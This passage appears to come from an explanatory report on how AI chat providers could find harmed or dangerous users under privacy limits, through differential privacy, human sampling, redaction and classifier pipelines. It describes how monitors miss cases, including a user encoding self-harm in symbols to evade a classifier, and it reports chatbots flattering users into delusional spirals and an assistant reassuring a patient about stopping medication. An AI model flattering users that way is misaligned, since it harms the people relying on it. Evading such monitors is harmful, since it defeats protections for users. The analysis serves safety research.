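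The system also does not yet protect against side channels, such as clues from the length of encrypted data or the time a program takes to run. According to Tandon, it was handling batches of up to about 100,000 inputs in June 2026, and the invented service would need 10,000 such batches a week.

### The limit on noticing one person

Differential privacy is meant to stop an attacker from using published statistics to learn about an individual user. The same protection limits how well a safety team can notice a dangerous user from those statistics.

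Suppose the team decides in advance which results will make it raise an alarm, and let S be the set of those results. D is the data with the dangerous user, and D′ is the same data without that user. The true-alarm rate is the probability of a result in S when the user is there, or Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The false-alarm rate is the probability when the user is not, or Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Putting these into the definition gives

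true-alarm rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

If ε is 1, δ is negligible and the team accepts a false alarm in 1 percent of weeks, it will notice the user at most 2.7 percent of the time. No test can do better, because the limit applies to every possible S. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) states the same bound for δ = 0. Kairouz and colleagues prove that limits of this kind, applied in both directions, are equivalent to the definition of differential privacy, so removing them would remove the guarantee.

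An alarm that went off for 90 percent of dangerous users and went off by mistake in 0.1 percent of weeks would require an ε of at least 6.8. Even then, it would not identify the user.

The limit extends to a group by adding its members one at a time. Each person can multiply the probability of an alarm by up to e^ε, so k people can multiply it by up to e^(kε). The δ terms grow too, but with δ at one in a million they stay negligible for small groups. The second column below uses ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

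| People affected | Highest possible true-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

For five people, the simple formula gives more than 100 percent, so the figure comes from the same limit applied to missed alarms. An ordinary noisy count gets reasonably close to these limits. If there are normally no cases and the team raises an alarm whenever the published count is five or more, it will raise a false alarm in 0.5 percent of weeks. It will notice five real cases 73 percent of the time and ten real cases 99.8 percent of the time.

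The table assumes that the guarantee covers each user. If it covers only single conversations, one person with four conversations can be as noticeable as a group of four people. This would make both dangerous users and patients easier to spot, to the same degree.

### What the three cases would look like

Differential privacy has almost no effect on Case A. The provider can publish its count of 150,000 users with noise of about 1.4, an error of roughly one part in 100,000. The detector's mistakes matter far more. In the first section, it wrongly flagged about 100,000 people, and adding noise neither fixes that nor makes it noticeably worse.

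Case B is also easy to count once somebody has specified what to look for. A model can check whether the assistant encouraged each user to stop treatment, and the provider can publish the count of 500 with the same noise of 1.4. But the model would have to be extremely precise, because wrongly flagging even one user in a million would add 100 false cases.

If nobody has named the problem, the model has to create a label for each user, such as "reassured about stopping epilepsy medication", and the program has to determine which labels are safe to publish. If the librarian were the only user with that label, the probability of publishing it without her data would be zero. Since e^ε times zero is still zero, the definition allows the label to appear with a probability of at most δ when her data is included.

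The program therefore needs a threshold. It adds noise to the number of users with each label and publishes the label only if the noisy count is above the threshold. With ε = 1, δ = one in a million and one label per user, the formula that Liu and colleagues use gives a threshold of 14. A label with 14 users then has a 27 percent chance of appearing, one with 15 has a 73 percent chance, and one with 20 is almost certain to appear. Allowing five labels per user would raise the threshold to 66, because the program would have to divide the same ε and δ among the five labels.

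A threshold of 14 is much better for Case B than a minimum cluster size of 500. It is also safer for the librarian, because planted conversations cannot defeat it. If all 500 users got the same label, the provider could find that label in a random sample of about 3 million users, which would include 15 of the 500 on average.

But the 500 people would probably not all get the same label. If one in twenty did, the whole service would have 25 such users, and the provider would have to analyse more than half of its 100 million users to expect to find 14 of them. Clustering similar labels would group more of the 500 together, but Urania's clusters would be at least as crowded as Clio's, and Case B would have little effect on their top keywords. Sampling and clustering are much bigger obstacles than the privacy threshold.

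In Case C, the definition rules out reliable detection. Suppose an analyst asks how many users are planning to attack a former employer, and the model correctly finds one. The published count will be 1 or more 73 percent of the time, but it would also be 1 or more 27 percent of the time if there were no such user. Any method that could reliably detect this user from the published counts could also reveal whether the librarian has epilepsy, because the privacy guarantee is the same for a diagnosis as for a plan to kill someone.

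This limit does not apply to someone who holds the raw conversations. A provider with readable records can run a classifier on this user's account and open the conversations, however much noise it adds to its public reports. Nobody at the company can do this if the conversations exist only in sealed hardware that releases nothing but noisy counts.

### Searching for exceptions

Some researchers have tried to protect most people's privacy while still identifying a few. The best-known proposal is *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016). It divides a population into targets, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease, and everyone else, whom it calls protected. The private data are people's contacts. An investigation, such as surveillance or a blood test, can reveal whether someone is a target, but the investigator can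 carry out only a limited number.

The search starts from one known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any further targets it finds. When it has exhausted a connected group, it looks for another by scoring everyone else on how much their contacts overlap with the known targets' contacts. It adds noise to these scores before choosing whom to investigate, so that the final list of targets reveals little about any protected person's contacts. The privacy loss depends on how many separate groups it finds, not on how many people it investigates.

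Kearns and colleagues tested this on two real networks, using a simulation to choose the targets. One network linked 235,710 film actors who had appeared together. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found nearly as many as an ordinary search. The gap was wider when targets were scattered among smaller groups. In all the tests, the factor e^ε stayed below 2 for protected people.

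Kearns and colleagues' definition deliberately gives the targets no guarantee. The larger sacrifice is that it doesn't protect innocent people from being investigated. They acknowledge that investigation is an intrusion, but their definition counts only what the final list reveals. They point out that a search could satisfy it perfectly, with ε = 0, by investigating everybody. By similar reasoning, a provider could read every conversation on its service and claim perfect privacy as long as it named only the dangerous users.

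The method also assumes that investigations are secret and never wrong, and that whether someone is a target is separate from their private data. Case C does not meet the last assumption, because the conversations are both the private data and the only evidence that the user is dangerous. Kearns and colleagues leave that problem open. The user in Case C also has no known accomplice from whom the search could start.

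Other researchers have studied how to find anomalies, meaning records unlike the others. Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, prove that a program satisfying ordinary differential privacy cannot do this well. Suppose two datasets differ by one record, and the correct answer is "normal" for the first and "anomalous" for the second. If the program wrongly answers "anomalous" on the first with probability p, it can correctly give that answer on the second with probability at most e^ε × p. If p is small, the program therefore misses the anomaly most of the time. On at least one of the two datasets, it must be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27 percent at ε = 1.

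Their alternative, sensitive privacy, fully protects records that are normal or would become normal after a small change in the data, and gives less protection to more isolated records. If an anomaly is defined as a record with at most 50 others similar to it, and a small change as adding or removing up to five records, the program's error rate for a record with no more than 25 similar ones would be below 1 percent even at ε = 0.25.

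Researchers disagree about whether unusual people should get less protection. *PCOR*, a 2021 paper on releasing the context of outliers, contrasts a proposal that tailors protection to outliers with another that gives them less, on the grounds that they are often faulty sensors that need to be found. Okada, Fukuchi and Kakizaki (2015), in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, avoid this choice by publishing noisy counts of outliers, but their method does not identify individual outliers.

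Reducing protection for outliers makes sense for faulty sensors, but unusual conversations often come from people with rare illnesses or speakers of uncommon languages. A librarian with epilepsy in a town of 4,000 might well stand out, so sensitive privacy could weaken the librarian's protection. It could still miss the dangerous user in Case C, whose messages would not stand out.

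## Having people read a sample of conversations

With clusters and noisy counts, the provider would probably find Case B only after someone thought to ask what the assistant tells people about stopping treatment. Someone reading whole conversations could find it without asking that question first. A doctor who opened the librarian's chat by chance would see the assistant reassuring a woman with epilepsy about giving up her tablets, and would probably object, even though no classifier had flagged the chat and no list of harms mentioned the problem.

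This is the main reason to have people read conversations when nothing has raised an alarm. Whether it is practical depends on how many they would have to read.

### How much reading it takes

Suppose a share p of all conversations contains a certain problem. The chance that n randomly chosen conversations include no example of it is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so a team has to read about 3/p conversations to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case.

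In Case A, one conversation in 6,667 shows signs of suicidal planning, so the team must read 20,000 conversations. In Case B, the rate is one in a million, so the team must read 3 million. The rule does not apply to Case C. If that user has only one conversation in a given week, the team must read 95 percent of that week's conversations. The table is based on two minutes per conversation and a 40-hour week for each reader.

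| | Case A: common known harm | Case B: rare unnamed harm | Case C: single dangerous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations to read | 20,000 | 3 million | 950 million |
| Hours | 667 | 100,000 | 32 million |
| Readers needed to finish in a week | 17 | 2,500 | 790,000 |
| Chance of opening an average user's chats within a year, if repeated weekly | 1% | 79% | Practically certain |

The last row shows the loss of privacy. The average user of this service has ten conversations a week. Reading enough conversations for Case A would leave nearly all users with none of theirs read, but a team that read enough for Case B every week would read at least one conversation from about four in five users over a year.

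Finding no harm in a sample is also weak evidence that none is occurring. If the team reads 20,000 conversations and sees no sign of a particular harm, it could still be occurring in 150,000 conversations a week.

Readers may also fail to recognise a case when they meet one. Doctors sometimes withdraw epilepsy medicine after two years without seizures, though gradually and under supervision, so a reader who looked it up might find the assistant's advice reasonable. If readers recognised only one in ten of the Case B conversations they met, they would need to read 30 million conversations to be fairly sure of recognising one. If they needed three examples to see a pattern, the team would have to read about 6.3 million to be fairly sure of meeting three, and those three would almost certainly go to three different people.

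A provider could do much better by sampling within a subject and choosing readers who know it. Suppose one conversation in 100 mentions a prescribed medicine, and software can pick those out. All of Case B would then be among 10 million conversations, and 25 pharmacists could read the necessary 30,000 in a week. Someone still has to choose the subject, but it is far easier to guess that medicine deserves attention than to guess what is going wrong there. This approach would miss harms in subjects that nobody considers risky.

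### Project Lily

In September 2026 Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors, for a project known internally as Project Lily, to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and critique the replies. Internal documents show that the contractors train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less eager to flatter and agree) and to stop presenting itself as human.

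Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that reviewers can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where in the world they may live, so leaving out the username protects them less than it seems to.

If each conversation took two minutes to read, 300 readers would get through 360,000 a week, and 3 million in a little over eight weeks. The comparison with Case B is rough, because rating a reply takes longer than reading it and the prompts may not be a random sample. But reading conversations at random would not take much more labour than a large provider already pays for.

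OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after the story appeared. One such page lists four reasons why authorised staff or outside service providers may open content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and to improve OpenAI's models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* also describes training on ChatGPT conversations as the default. A careful user could have worked out that contractors might read a chat, but someone who works with the prompts told Cox that most users would never imagine it.

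Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, the review covers only users who have turned on the relevant setting. Anthropic separates their chats from their user IDs before any review and limits access to a small number of people involved in training.

European law may require more than a help page. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not a later recipient could identify them. As Constantin points out, the duty therefore applies even if a contractor could not work out who wrote a prompt. It is uncertain whether OpenAI's policies, which mention outside service providers, tell users clearly enough.

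Two ChatGPT users have also brought a proposed class action objecting to "strangers" reviewing millions of private chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The number is an allegation, but it is plausible, since 300 full-time readers could read a million chats in three weeks.

### What product review does for safety

A contractor on a project like Lily judges the assistant's reply, while someone reading to protect users would ask what is happening to the person and whether it is happening to others. These two kinds of reading overlap. The assistant's constant agreement was part of what went wrong in the persecution conversations that Sharma and colleagues described, and Cox mentions lawsuits that partly blame an overly sycophantic ChatGPT model for several suicides. Training the assistant to flatter less could protect many people whose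 conversations no contractor opens. This is probably the largest safety benefit of product review, and it doesn't require anyone to know who the users are.

Product review helps the person in the chat much less. A contractor who read a chat from one of the 150,000 people in Case A could give the reply a low rating, but the rating would not reach the user, who may have written the message days or weeks earlier. To help, the contractor would need a way to send the chat to a safety team, which would then need a way to find the account. Separating chats from user IDs, as Anthropic does, protects users from curious reviewers but makes the account harder to find.

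In Case B, product review might make things worse. The assistant's reply to the librarian was warm and clear, and she thanked it. A contractor without medical training could easily rate the reply highly, and training on such ratings would teach the assistant to give the same reassurance more often.

To a contractor, the user in Case C would probably look like someone writing fiction. A memory summary that mentioned a grudge against a former employer might make the violent scene more worrying, so a detail that weakens the user's anonymity could also help the contractor notice danger. But the contractor would have to be looking for danger and be one of the very few people who see that chat.

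### How software removes personal details

According to Constantin, OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to strip personal information from the prompts. OpenAI released a public version in April 2026. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so outsiders can test it.

According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), the model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the words on both sides of each token to estimate the probability that the token is ordinary text or belongs to one of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, dates, web addresses, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A second step then finds the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which makes it more likely to label "Ben Morgan" as one name than to label only half of it. Other software can then replace each labeled detail with a placeholder. The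 operator can adjust the second step to catch more details, but this also hides more harmless text.

OpenAI's own tests show how much the results depend on the material.

| Test material (all synthetic) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark in six languages | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Medical consultations and legal questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| Short examples with a clue before the detail | 86.3% | 95.1% |
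| Short examples with no clue | 58.4% | 81.6% |

Precision on medical and legal questions is low partly because that dataset counts only details about the person asking, while the filter also hid other people's names. Recall is more worrying for users, because the reader sees every detail the filter misses. Further training on a tenth of the dataset raised both precision and recall to about 96 percent. OpenAI has tuned another version for internal use, so the filter used on Project Lily may have different error rates from the public model.

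The filter caught 92 percent of phone numbers when a clue such as "this is my home landline number" came first, and 32 percent when there was no clue. For addresses, the figures were 41 and 21 percent. The filter also did poorly when someone defined a code word early in a conversation and used it much later. In one example, a user says that "marigold" will mean an electricity account number, then gives the number after a long stretch of unrelated chat.

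In outside tests, the filter also does worst on medical and legal text, the kind that matters for confidential conversations. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation on 32 datasets, reports F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, with 1 as perfect. The filter scored 0.86 on synthetic personal details, 0.60 on customer support and 0.46 on medical and legal text. Its performance fell sharply on non-Latin scripts, which suggests that a user's protection depends partly on the language they write in.

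Even a low error rate per detail can leave most documents with a leak. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested tools that remove names from criminal cases to hide the race of the people involved from prosecutors. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6 percent of cases, and a tool based on the much larger GPT-5.4 did so in 22.8 percent. The researchers were comparing both with their own tool, but the first figure is not surprising. Software with a 95 percent chance of catching each name will miss at least one in 64 percent of files that contain 20 names.

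Most chats contain far fewer identifiers than a criminal case, and removing details such as phone numbers works fairly well. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) found phone numbers in 0.41 percent of conversations in WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic's research partners practised on. At that rate, the 20,000 conversations for Case A would include 82 with a phone number, and a filter that caught 92 percent of them would leave about seven for readers to see.

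Redaction works less well for details that are revealing only in context. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 people marked what they would hide in a set of documents. They agreed with the researchers on 89.4 percent of the details that must always be removed, but on only 47.7 percent of those that depend on the situation. On the 48 documents in that comparison, the best AI models scored slightly higher than the people (0.81 against 0.77, where 1 is perfect). Part of the remaining problem is therefore that people disagree about what to remove.

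The filter might hide the name of the librarian's town, but it has no category for her job or her illness. OpenAI designed it to focus on identifiers and often leave other context in place, so a contractor who lived nearby might still recognise her. A stricter filter could also remove the illness and the medicine, but then a doctor reviewing the conversation couldn't tell whether the advice was wrong. OpenAI warns that the filter is not "an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee".

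### Reading only with users' consent

If software cannot make a conversation anonymous, a provider could read only conversations from people who have agreed to let it. It can ask for permission in the settings, read chats that users attach to a rating or complaint, or use collections of chats that people have donated to research.

Permission given through a settings page is not always a deliberate choice. ChatGPT includes users unless they opt out, so the pool contains many people who have never thought about the setting. Asking users to opt in gives better evidence of consent but will probably bring in fewer people. OpenAI does not use business customers' data to improve its models by default, but an organisation can choose to share feedback or the text that passes through its account. If a counselling app did so, it would still need to ask its users for their own consent.

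Feedback shows readers which conversation to look at and why, which works well when the user has noticed a wrong answer. But Sharma and colleagues found that users rated the potentially harmful conversations in their study more favourably than usual, and someone planning suicide is unlikely to stop and rate the reply. A provider that reads only complaints will therefore miss some of the worst conversations. It should also read a sample of the conversations that users liked, especially those about health.

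An advantage of donated sets is that outsiders can read them. WildChat is the largest public collection of its kind, with 1,039,785 transcripts from people who agreed to take part. If harms were as common in WildChat as on the invented service, it would contain about 156 conversations like those in Case A and one like those in Case B. But it covers April 2023 to May 1, 2024, so it cannot contain examples of a fault that a model update introduced last month.

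Researchers also narrow such sets before reading them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with WildChat's 478,498 English transcripts, removed those with immediate refusals and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. This is reasonable for a study of ordinary failures, but it would leave out someone in distress who wrote in Turkish, and perhaps a dangerous user whose requests looked like attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

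| Source | Case A: common known harm | Case B: rare unnamed harm | Case C: single dangerous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission in the settings | Misses people too ashamed or afraid to share | Includes those who agree, mixed with ordinary health advice | Misses a user who refuses |
| Chats attached to feedback | Misses most people in crisis | Mostly thumbs-up, if users rate them at all | Almost certainly misses the user |
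| Donated sets | Includes some older examples | Misses any recent fault | Almost certainly misses the user |

These gaps can distort the figures badly. Suppose 40 percent of all users let the provider read their chats, but only 10 percent of those with suicidal plans do. Readers would find suicidal planning at a quarter of its true rate, and would need to read 80,000 conversations to be fairly sure of finding one case. The provider could not correct for this using only the conversations it was allowed to read, because it would not know how many people in crisis had refused.

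A small random sample of everyone's conversations would avoid that bias. For Case A, 20,000 conversations a week would be enough. If the provider announced the practice plainly in the interface, users would at least know about it, but those most afraid of having their conversations read could still leave the service or switch to a mode in which nobody can read them.

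## Flagging conversations automatically for human review

A random sample of 20,000 conversations would include only about three from the 150,000 people in Case A. To find more of these conversations, the provider can have software scan every conversation and flag the worrying ones for human review. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, and it spares most users from having a stranger read their chats. But reviewers see only what the software flags, and when a problem is rare, most of the flagged conversations are harmless.

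### From scan to decision

OpenAI set out its procedure for threats of violence in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a further check by a stronger model, which the company uses for subjects such as self-harm. Put together, the steps are:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.
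2. Small, fast classifiers pick out anything that might concern a given subject. OpenAI sets them for high recall, so they also catch a lot of harmless text.
3. A reasoning model called Safety Reasoner examines what they caught and sorts it into detailed categories based on a written policy.
4. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time.
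5. The reviewers dismiss the case, act against the account, or escalate it to colleagues who assess the risk in more depth. A ban can cover the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

OpenAI does not run Safety Reasoner on everything because it is slow and uses a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of the total.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that each detect one kind of violation during a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, for example, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's next reply or, in a few cases, stop Claude from replying. This doesn't require a person to read the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, another classifier detects signs of suicide and self-harm and triggers a banner with helplines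 and other sources of support.

Few figures show how many cases reach each step. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) counts 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025, for violations of every kind. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI reported users to the authorities over 200 times, but it gave no earlier figure to compare this with (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Flagging a conversation does not guarantee action, as OpenAI's failure to alert police before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, showed.

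### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the invented service runs a classifier that correctly flags 90 percent of users with suicidal plans and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Each week it flags 135,000 of the 150,000 people in Case A, along with 998,500 people who have no such plans. About 12 percent of the 1.13 million flagged users are real cases.

If each flagged conversation takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 94,000 hours a week, or about 2,400 full-time reviewers. Reviewing them quickly is even harder. ChatGPT has an optional feature that can alert someone the user has chosen when the user may be at risk of self-harm. A human reviews the case first, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under an hour for that review. The hypothetical service would need more than 560 people reading at any moment, day and night, to meet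 that target for every flag.

A good classifier can have these error rates. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In Case A, there are 666 people without suicidal plans for each person with them, so a small error rate among the 666 produces more than one false flag for each real case.

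When the danger is rarer, even a much better classifier produces mostly false alarms. If 100 users are planning violence and the false-alarm rate is 0.01 percent, the classifier finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 10,000 other people, or 111 for every real case it finds. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred flags on crime writers and angry employees may well dismiss the next one too, even if it is real.

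A stronger model can remove most of the wrong flags before anyone reads them. The table assumes this model keeps 85 percent of the real cases it receives and 2 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Case A, classifier only | Case A, with stronger model | 100 violent users, classifier only | 100 violent users, with stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases sent to reviewers | 135,000 | 114,750 | 90 | 77 |
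| Wrong flags sent to reviewers | 998,500 | 19,970 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Precision | 12% | 85% | 0.9% | 28% |
| Hours of reading a week | 94,000 | 11,000 | 840 | 23 |
| Real cases missed | 15,000 | 35,250 | 10 | 23 |

In Case A, the stronger model cuts the reviewers' reading by 88 percent and keeps them from opening the chats of nearly a million people. It also screens out 20,250 people who are planning suicide. It can't recover the 15,000 whom the classifier missed, because their conversations never reach it.

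### How good real detectors are

The assumptions in the table are close to a result from Microsoft. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a detector for eight risky chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to be conscious or promising always to agree with the user. They set a classifier that needs little compute to catch at least 90 percent of examples, then had a large language model check what it flagged. The combination reached 86 percent precision and 76 percent recall. On ordinary conversations from WildChat, it needed 97.1 percent fewer calls to the large model than checking everything. However, these behaviours were far more common in the test set used to measure precision and recall than in normal traffic, and precision falls as real cases become rarer.

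*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that effect in an audit of Ash, a chatbot made for mental-health support. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen sessions without seeing how the software had classified them. Six sessions contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. A language model acting as a judge had flagged all six, plus five others, so its precision was 55 percent. It wrongly flagged only 0.8 percent of the harmless sessions, but on the invented service, where suicidal planning is rarer, the same error rate would produce 840,000 wrong flags. Precision there would be 15 percent even if the model caught every real case, and six cases are too few to show that it would.

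The audit also tested Ash's regular safety classifier on 20,000 sessions. The classifier missed 80 sessions that the judge had flagged and clinicians then confirmed. It flagged 456 others that the judge had also flagged, so even if all of those were real, it caught at most about 85 percent of the real cases the judge found. Most of the audit's authors work for the company that makes Ash, though this finding is unfavorable to the company. The misses mattered less because the chatbot itself offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 sessions.

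Detectors can do worse on other kinds of misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares six methods of spotting hackers in long sessions with AI models. With the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, the methods caught 53 to 71 percent of the harmful sessions. On a separate set of harmless coding sessions, they flagged 0.13 to 2.4 percent, so a threshold chosen on test data may give a different false alarm rate in real use. At 71 percent recall, the provider in Case A would miss 43,500 people even before the stronger model dropped anyone.

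Detectors are more likely to miss some users than others. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when the company's systems failed to block something they should have, the classifier had usually rated it less serious than it was. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier was not triggered. Users who hide a plan in a story or a joke are probably also easy to miss. A provider can catch more of these users by lowering the threshold for flagging, but this will also produce more wrong flags.

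A better classifier can reduce wrong flags without this trade-off. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that, in early tests, a new tool for finding images of child sexual abuse flagged 48 percent fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. The same improvement in Case A would cut the flags from 1.13 million to about 590,000 without missing any more people. Images may be easier to judge than conversations, though, because a reviewer does not need to know what the sender meant.

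### Harm that builds up slowly

Scoring messages one at a time works badly for delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, so a classifier that flagged every instance would flag most of them. The researchers confirmed suicidal thoughts in only 69 messages, about one in 5,700, so a suicide classifier would have had few chances to flag these users, one of whom died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

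A chatbot may not have to say anything false to mislead users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a simulation in which a chatbot that could give only true information, but tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, led some of them into firm false beliefs. A reviewer who checked only the accuracy of each reply would miss this problem.

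Repeated risky behaviour is a more useful sign than a single instance. Akpinar and colleagues ran their detector on 705 conversations from users in the same research project. Once a risky behaviour had appeared in a reply, it was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next, depending on the behaviour. A provider could therefore ignore single instances and react to repeated ones. Nobody has yet shown which patterns of repetition predict harm to users, and Akpinar and colleagues warn against using the detections to judge particular users.

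It is also hard to say when a reviewer should step in. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that chatbots behaved more worryingly as 810 simulated conversations went on. Some conversations worsened gradually, others went wrong almost at once, and some recovered. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), clinicians who agreed that a conversation was risky placed the start of the risk at the same message only 61.3 percent of the time. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a study of Chinese group chats, found that models could recognise harmless conversations after seeing 30 percent of the text but needed much more to recognise suicidal thoughts. An early check can therefore clear many people, but only provisionally.

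Assistants have had a similar weakness in their own replies. In Anthropic's tests from late 2025, its models responded appropriately to about 99 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78 percent. The longer tests also checked more things, so length may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic has since released newer models, but *DelusionEval* (2026), which replays real conversations from 18 users who had experienced delusional spirals, found that current chatbots still behave in ways that feed such spirals.

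### Carrying warnings from one chat to the next

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had become better at recognising danger that emerges over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. A specially trained model writes them in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

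| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations | 39% | 52% |

These are relative improvements on deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent or from 20 to 30 percent. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Those scores are fairly good, but a summary that confused a novelist with one of their characters could cause ChatGPT to respond more cautiously to an innocent person in later chats.

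In Case C, the summaries would help only partly. The question about opening hours on day 1 is harmless, so there would be no reason for the model to record it. The model might note the rage at the former employer on day 20, and ChatGPT could then respond more cautiously to the violent scene on day 45. The summaries still wouldn't mention the building. OpenAI also presents them as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies, not to alert reviewers.

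*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a more thorough method that Anthropic has used to monitor models that operate a computer. A model first summarises every interaction, whether or not it looks dangerous. A second round combines up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that rates the potential harm and cites examples. If a reviewer finds the report worrying, they read the cited examples and a random selection of the user's other prompts. The method was designed for abuse such as click farms, which defraud advertisers with huge numbers of fake clicks, each harmless alone. Staff judged 96 percent of the first-round summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to assess harm. An outside test in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) supports summarising first. Monitors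 caught more malicious tasks when they summarised an agent's actions before judging them.

Applied to ordinary chats, this could put all three of the Case C conversations into one report. The provider would have to keep the summaries for at least 45 days and link them to one person, and the linking fails if the user has two accounts. On day 1 nothing distinguishes this user from anybody else asking when a building opens, so the provider would have to summarise everyone's conversations, and the librarian's epilepsy would go into a report as well.

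Linking would greatly narrow the search. Suppose that over 45 days, 5 percent of users ask about a building's opening hours, 1 percent rage about a former employer and 2 percent ask for a violent scene. If the three are unrelated, about one user in 100,000 will do all of them by chance, or 1,000 people on the invented service. Reviewers could read 1,000 histories in a few days, and they might recognise the dangerous one. But a rule for this combination would miss an attacker who asked about parking and wrote a song instead. Adding rules for a hundred equally rare combinations could flag as many as 100,000 people, nearly all of them innocent.

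### Harms that no classifier describes

Developers usually train a safety classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Nobody has labelled any examples of Case B, so the librarian's conversation would pass every check. Lowering the threshold on a suicide classifier would only produce more wrong flags about suicide.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts how ChatGPT began acting like a confidant, praising users' ideas and offering to help them talk to spirits. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, and the company did not see how widespread the problem was.

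Software can catch some harms that its designers did not list. Anthropic instructs its summarising model to flag anything overtly harmful, and the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions did not mention. But those attempts look dangerous to almost anyone, unlike the librarian's conversation, and the method usually examines one user at a time. In Case B, the first warning might well come from outside, perhaps from a neurologist whose patients keep repeating the same advice. Anthropic has a separate procedure for safety concerns reported by users or third parties.

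The search becomes much easier once somebody has described the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work from a written policy instead of labelled examples, so staff could write a definition of Case B and start looking the same day. With 90 percent recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the search would find 450 of the 500 users and wrongly flag 10,000 others. A second check as good as the one in the table would leave 383 real cases and 200 wrong ones, few enough for two doctors to read in a week. OpenAI cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform these models, but no such examples exist for a newly discovered harm.

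### Who bears the errors

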